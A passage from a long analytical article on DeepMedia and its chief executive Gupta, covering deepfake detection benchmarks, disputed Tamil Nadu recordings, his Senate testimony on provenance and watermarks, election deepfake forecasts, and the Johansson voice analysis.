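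The results of a 2025 competition were just as uneven. *AV-Deepfake1M++*, the paper describing the competition's dataset, reports that the best team reached an AUC of 0.9783 on whole videos. Xception, an older model that researchers often use for comparison, scored 0.5509, where random guessing would score 0.5. A detector can therefore do very well on difficult material when its developers know what kind to prepare for, as the winners did.

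DeepMedia's customers would learn more from a test that the company could not prepare for so closely. Biometric Update's *New Microsoft benchmark for evaluating deepfake detection prioritizes breadth* describes a public benchmark of AI-generated images, audio and video that Microsoft, Northwestern University and the human rights group WITNESS released in July 2025. Microsoft last updated the benchmark in spring 2026 and does not allow developers to train their detectors on it.

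## Gupta as public spokesperson, from 2023 to the present

By 2023, journalists were asking Gupta not only about his company but also whether particular recordings were real. In one case they also asked two other teams, which allows a rare comparison between DeepMedia's judgement and that of other experts.

### Two recordings from Tamil Nadu

In April 2023, K. Annamalai, who led the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) in the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu, released a noisy 26-second recording. The speaker appeared to be Palanivel Thiagarajan, the state's finance minister, accusing members of his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Annamalai soon released a second, much clearer recording, 56 seconds long, in which the voice disparaged Thiagarajan's party and praised the BJP. Thiagarajan said both recordings were fabricated.

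For Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023), journalists sent the clips to a rapid-response network run by Witness, a human rights group. Three teams examined them:

| Team | Method | First clip | Second clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia | Human listeners, then its own detector | Inconclusive | Authentic, with 87% confidence |
| University of Naples Federico II | Comparison with 50 minutes of Thiagarajan's speeches | Authentic at first, then less like him, perhaps because of noise | Authentic throughout |
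| Reality Defender | Detectors and human experts | Very likely fake | Likely authentic |

The agreement on the second clip is fairly strong evidence, because the teams did not all use the same method. The Naples researchers measured how closely the voice resembled Thiagarajan's, while DeepMedia looked for signs that a machine had made it. Gupta said that it would be "extremely difficult" for a text-to-speech system to produce a southern Indian accent of that quality. This argument was reasonable in 2023, but it depended on the limits of generators at the time and would be much weaker today.

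The 87% is the detector's confidence score. It would mean an 87% chance that the clip was genuine only if DeepMedia had checked that about 87 of every 100 clips with that score were real. On the first clip, DeepMedia thought the voice might be AI-generated but declined to decide because of the noise. The other two teams disagreed widely, so that caution looks sensible, though nobody has established which of them was right.

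Rest of World suggested that this might be India's first prominent case of the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as a deepfake. The person doesn't have to produce a forgery, because the public already knows that good ones exist. Thiagarajan supported his denial by pointing to AI-generated songs in the style of Drake and The Weeknd. "The bigger threat now is that everyone has plausible deniability, right?" Gupta said.

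Detectors can reduce this advantage by showing that a recording is real, as all three teams tried to do with the second clip. But an inconclusive result doesn't disprove a denial, and a false positive would lend expert support to a false one.

### What Gupta told the Senate

Gupta returned to deniability in his testimony to the Senate subcommittee on 16 April 2024. He began with examples of deepfakes that had already entered politics:

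- A robocall in a copy of President Joe Biden's voice had caused voter intimidation and confusion.
- Fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest were a form of "virtual political assassination".
- The invented Clinton endorsement of DeSantis showed how a fake could redirect a political story.
- Manipulated images of Trump with Black supporters, and New York mayor Eric Adams speaking Spanish, gave an illusion of popular support.

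Adams is an awkward example for a company that sells dubbing. He approved the robocalls, which used AI to put his voice into Spanish, a service much like DubSync's. The calls could still count as deepfakes under Gupta's definition if they misled people into thinking that Adams spoke Spanish, so even an authorised dub can be a deepfake if nobody tells the audience that it is dubbed.

Gupta called plausible deniability the "most alarming" aspect of deepfakes. A fake arrest photograph mainly harms the person in it, but general doubt about recordings helps anyone with something to hide, including people no forger has targeted.

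He also called deepfakes "a clear market failure". In economics, one kind of market failure is a negative externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Someone who makes a political deepfake may gain from it, while everyone else is left with less trustworthy information. Internalising the cost means making the person responsible bear it, usually through a tax, a fine or legal liability.

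Gupta recommended "smart regulation and industry collaboration" but did not propose a specific rule. He argued that regulation could make the generative AI market safer and speed up its growth. He was more specific about detection, and wanted the military and intelligence agencies, which were among DeepMedia's customers or potential customers, to take an active part in it.

Detection needs a law behind it to make forgers pay for the harm they cause, since the platform or government agency pays for the software and the forger pays nothing. According to Tuquero (2024), in *'Not the AI election'*, a street magician made the audio for the Biden robocall in 20 minutes for $1, and the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

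### Watermarks, metadata and provenance

After the hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar asked why watermarking alone would not be enough. Deep Media's answer in *Questions for the Record* (2024) covers three techniques.

A watermark is a pattern hidden in the picture or sound. Forgers can train software to find and remove it, and a weak one may disappear when a website compresses the file. Watermarks also help only if many companies adopt them.

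Metadata is information stored with a file, such as when and on what device someone made it. Forgers can change or delete it, and many genuine files have none, so its absence proves little.

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one pixel changes the code. Comparing a file's hash with the original's shows whether the file has changed but not how, so a genuine video that a website has slightly compressed fails the check just as a deepfake does. The person checking also needs a trusted record of the original's hash.

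Deep Media recommended combining the techniques, an approach it called "Defense in Depth". Supporters of provenance standards can reply that the standards already do this. The best-known standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. Under C2PA, a camera or editing program attaches a record of the file's origin, adds a hash and signs both cryptographically. A forger can delete the record but cannot alter it without invalidating the signature.

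This answers much of DeepMedia's criticism of hashes. The hash travels with the file, so nobody has to keep a central database of originals. If an editor resizes a picture in compatible software, the program records the change and signs a new hash. An invisible watermark can also help people recover the record after a website has stripped it. Supporters add that the aim is to let honest publishers prove where their material came from, which remains possible however good the generators become.

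But a signature shows only who vouched for a file and whether it has changed since. A camera can put a valid signature on a photograph of a fake picture on a screen. Provenance is also little help with recordings like those from Tamil Nadu, because someone who secretly records a minister has good reason not to sign the recording. A detector may be the only technical check available for such material, and Gupta is right that provenance cannot replace detection.

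Gupta had a commercial interest in this argument, since DeepMedia sells detectors. He praised Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes provenance labels, and called watermarks and metadata "important first steps", but he was harder on them than on his own product. In the testimony and the written answer, he explained how the other techniques fail but did not mention false positives or the difficulty detectors have with unfamiliar generators.

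### "The deepfake election"

In August 2023, Gupta told Tech Brew that "the 2024 election is going to be the deepfake election". The following April he told senators to expect "major problems" from deepfakes within three to six months, which meant by mid-October, just before the vote.

Deepfakes did appear in the campaign, but later studies do not support the forecast. For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in 2024 elections worldwide, collected by WIRED. Half involved no intent to deceive. For the other 39, they estimated that making similar material without AI would have cost at most a few hundred dollars.

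Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the News Literacy Project, which found that misinformation about the US election used "cheap fakes", deceptive material made without AI, seven times as often as AI-generated content. One cheap fake was a speech by Kamala Harris, slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words. Gupta had warned senators about simple "shallowfakes", but he meant easy uses of AI, so his term doesn't cover cheap fakes. A detector that looks for AI-generated faces and voices might also miss the Harris video, because the face and voice were hers.

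Tuquero reports that Meta's figures were also low, with AI content about elections, politics and social topics making up less than 1% of all the misinformation that fact-checkers rated for the company. All these counts miss fakes that nobody noticed. The warnings may also have helped to prevent the problem. Daniel Schiff, a technology policy researcher at Purdue University, told Tuquero that detection, public awareness and outright bans had all mattered. That is plausible, but it is hard to know whether these measures prevented a disaster or whether one was never likely.

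Gupta's warning about deniability proved more accurate. Trump falsely said that AI had generated a montage of his gaffes and a picture of a crowd of Harris supporters. Mark Robinson, then lieutenant governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN reported on offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum. These cases show that politicians tried to exploit the liar's dividend, but not how many voters believed them.

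Gupta may have been two years early about the amount of AI in American campaigns. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counts at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI in the midterm campaign by 4 September 2026, up from 33 in May. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) gives the project's October total as 220 ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle.

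That is a huge increase, but the count includes ads that openly disclosed their use of AI, and an ad's cost is weak evidence of whether it misled anyone. Ten days before the vote, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the effect on the election was yet to be seen. The experts in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) feared that voters would begin to doubt real material too, which was Gupta's main concern in the Senate.

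In the same 2023 interview, Gupta said that "deepfakes are detectable" and that the harder problems were working at scale with the platforms and getting people to believe the results. His point about the harder problems was perceptive, but his claim about detection is too simple. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests in which most popular chatbots could not recognise AI-generated media, even when they had made it themselves. *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Hany Farid, who had criticised the detection industry's accuracy claims in 2024, had come to doubt his own abilities. Neither example tests specialised software like DeepID, but both suggest that detection had become harder for the people and tools that voters might turn to.

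### Claims about China, Iran and Russia

In its answer to Klobuchar, Deep Media referred to "recent discoveries confirming China and Iran's Deepfake influence targeting the US 2020 election". It cited no source, but almost certainly meant a CNN report (2024), published a month after the hearing, that described the intelligence as previously unreported.

According to CNN, Chinese and Iranian operatives prepared deepfake audio or video in 2020 but never released it. CNN's sources did not know what it depicted or why the operatives held it back. A former senior official said that some colleagues who saw the intelligence were unimpressed and doubted that either country could seriously affect the election this way. The two governments had shown an interest in deepfakes, but unreleased fakes could not have influenced voters, so the company's wording greatly overstates the finding.

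Another expert in the report, Lee Foster, said that foreign propagandists mainly struggled to get their material in front of the right people, and that AI had not solved this problem. DeepMedia did not mention this objection in its answer, though it also applies to Gupta's broader argument that cheaper and better fakes would lead to major problems.

An earlier claim about Russia appears to be simply wrong. In its November 2023 slides, DeepMedia stated that the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 "utilized AI-driven techniques" to spread rapidly. The US government's technical account, CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017), describes conventional methods:

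1. The attackers used a backdoor in the Ukrainian accounting program M.E.Doc to get into the first computers.
2. The malware stole Windows passwords and other credentials with a modified version of a tool called Mimikatz.
3. It used those credentials and ordinary Windows administration tools to enter other computers on the network.
4. It also scanned for machines without a recent security update and broke into them with a known exploit, EternalBlue.

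NotPetya spread quickly because it automated these steps, which did not require AI. The attack also did not involve deepfakes, so the error does not affect DeepMedia's detection results. But the company used the example to persuade researchers, who had reason to expect accurate history, that hostile states were already using AI against their enemies.

### Scarlett Johansson and the Sky voice

In May 2024, Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of imitating her in Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices. She had turned down a request from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to license her voice. On the day the company unveiled its updated assistant, Altman posted the single word "her", the title of a film in which Johansson plays an AI.

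IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match* (2024) reported Gupta's own analysis. DeepMedia had compared the two voices with voice biometrics, software that reduces the characteristics of a voice to numbers and measures how close two recordings are. Gupta said the company had trained its software on both real and synthetic voices, which it believed made comparisons more reliable. The company found no evidence of a match, and Gupta concluded that OpenAI was "very unlikely" to have cloned Johansson's voice. The article gives no similarity score, threshold or description of the recordings, so other experts could not repeat the test from it.

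NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) reported a more complicated result from researchers at Arizona State University. They compared Sky with about 600 professional actresses and found that Johansson's voice was closer to it than 98% of the others. They also estimated that the two voices came from vocal tracts of identical length. But Sky's voice was slightly higher and less breathy, and the software often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as closer matches. The researchers judged the voices "similar but likely not identical".

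The two findings are compatible, because a voice can resemble Johansson's without being hers. The strongest evidence against cloning came from reporting rather than acoustic analysis. According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, OpenAI had hired another actor months before Altman contacted Johansson, and that actor's natural voice sounded identical to Sky in brief test recordings. The Post published this three weeks before IT Brew's article, so Gupta's analysis supported a conclusion that already had better evidence.

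Gupta acknowledged the limits of the test, saying that no system was perfect and that only OpenAI knew whether it had used Johansson's voice in training. The result also could not settle whether Johansson had a legal case. In the 1980s, Ford hired an impersonator after Bette Midler refused to appear in its advertisements, and Midler won in court even though the voice was not hers.

### From the Senate to the last confirmed date

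On 4 June 2024, Deep Media listed an appearance with executives from Adobe and Microsoft at a UN summit on AI in Geneva. The appearance fits Gupta's view that detection should add to provenance standards, whose main backers include Adobe and Microsoft. In October, Gupta called the damage that deepfakes do to truth a "systemic risk" to the US military and other government agencies, Edwards reported.

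The NAB Show convention scheduled Gupta to speak about provenance again on 7 April 2025, in a 20-minute talk called "When C2PA Breaks Down: Protecting Broadcast Integrity in the Age of AI". The title suggests a more pointed version of his Senate argument, for an audience that might adopt the standard. It does not show whether he meant to criticise C2PA itself or to explain what a broadcaster should do with a file without valid credentials.

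The convention's programme is the last dated source that identifies Gupta as DeepMedia's chief executive. A week later, on 15 April 2025, Gartner updated its description of the company, listing it as a private San Francisco business focused on deepfake detection, with 11 to 50 employees. DeepMedia had about 20 people in 2022, so there is no clear sign that it had grown or shrunk.

Deep Media lists the Defense Department and unnamed "major tech companies" as current customers on its undated company page. The 18-month Army contract it won in January 2025 could have kept it in government work until about July 2026, but the award does not show that the work continued for the full term.
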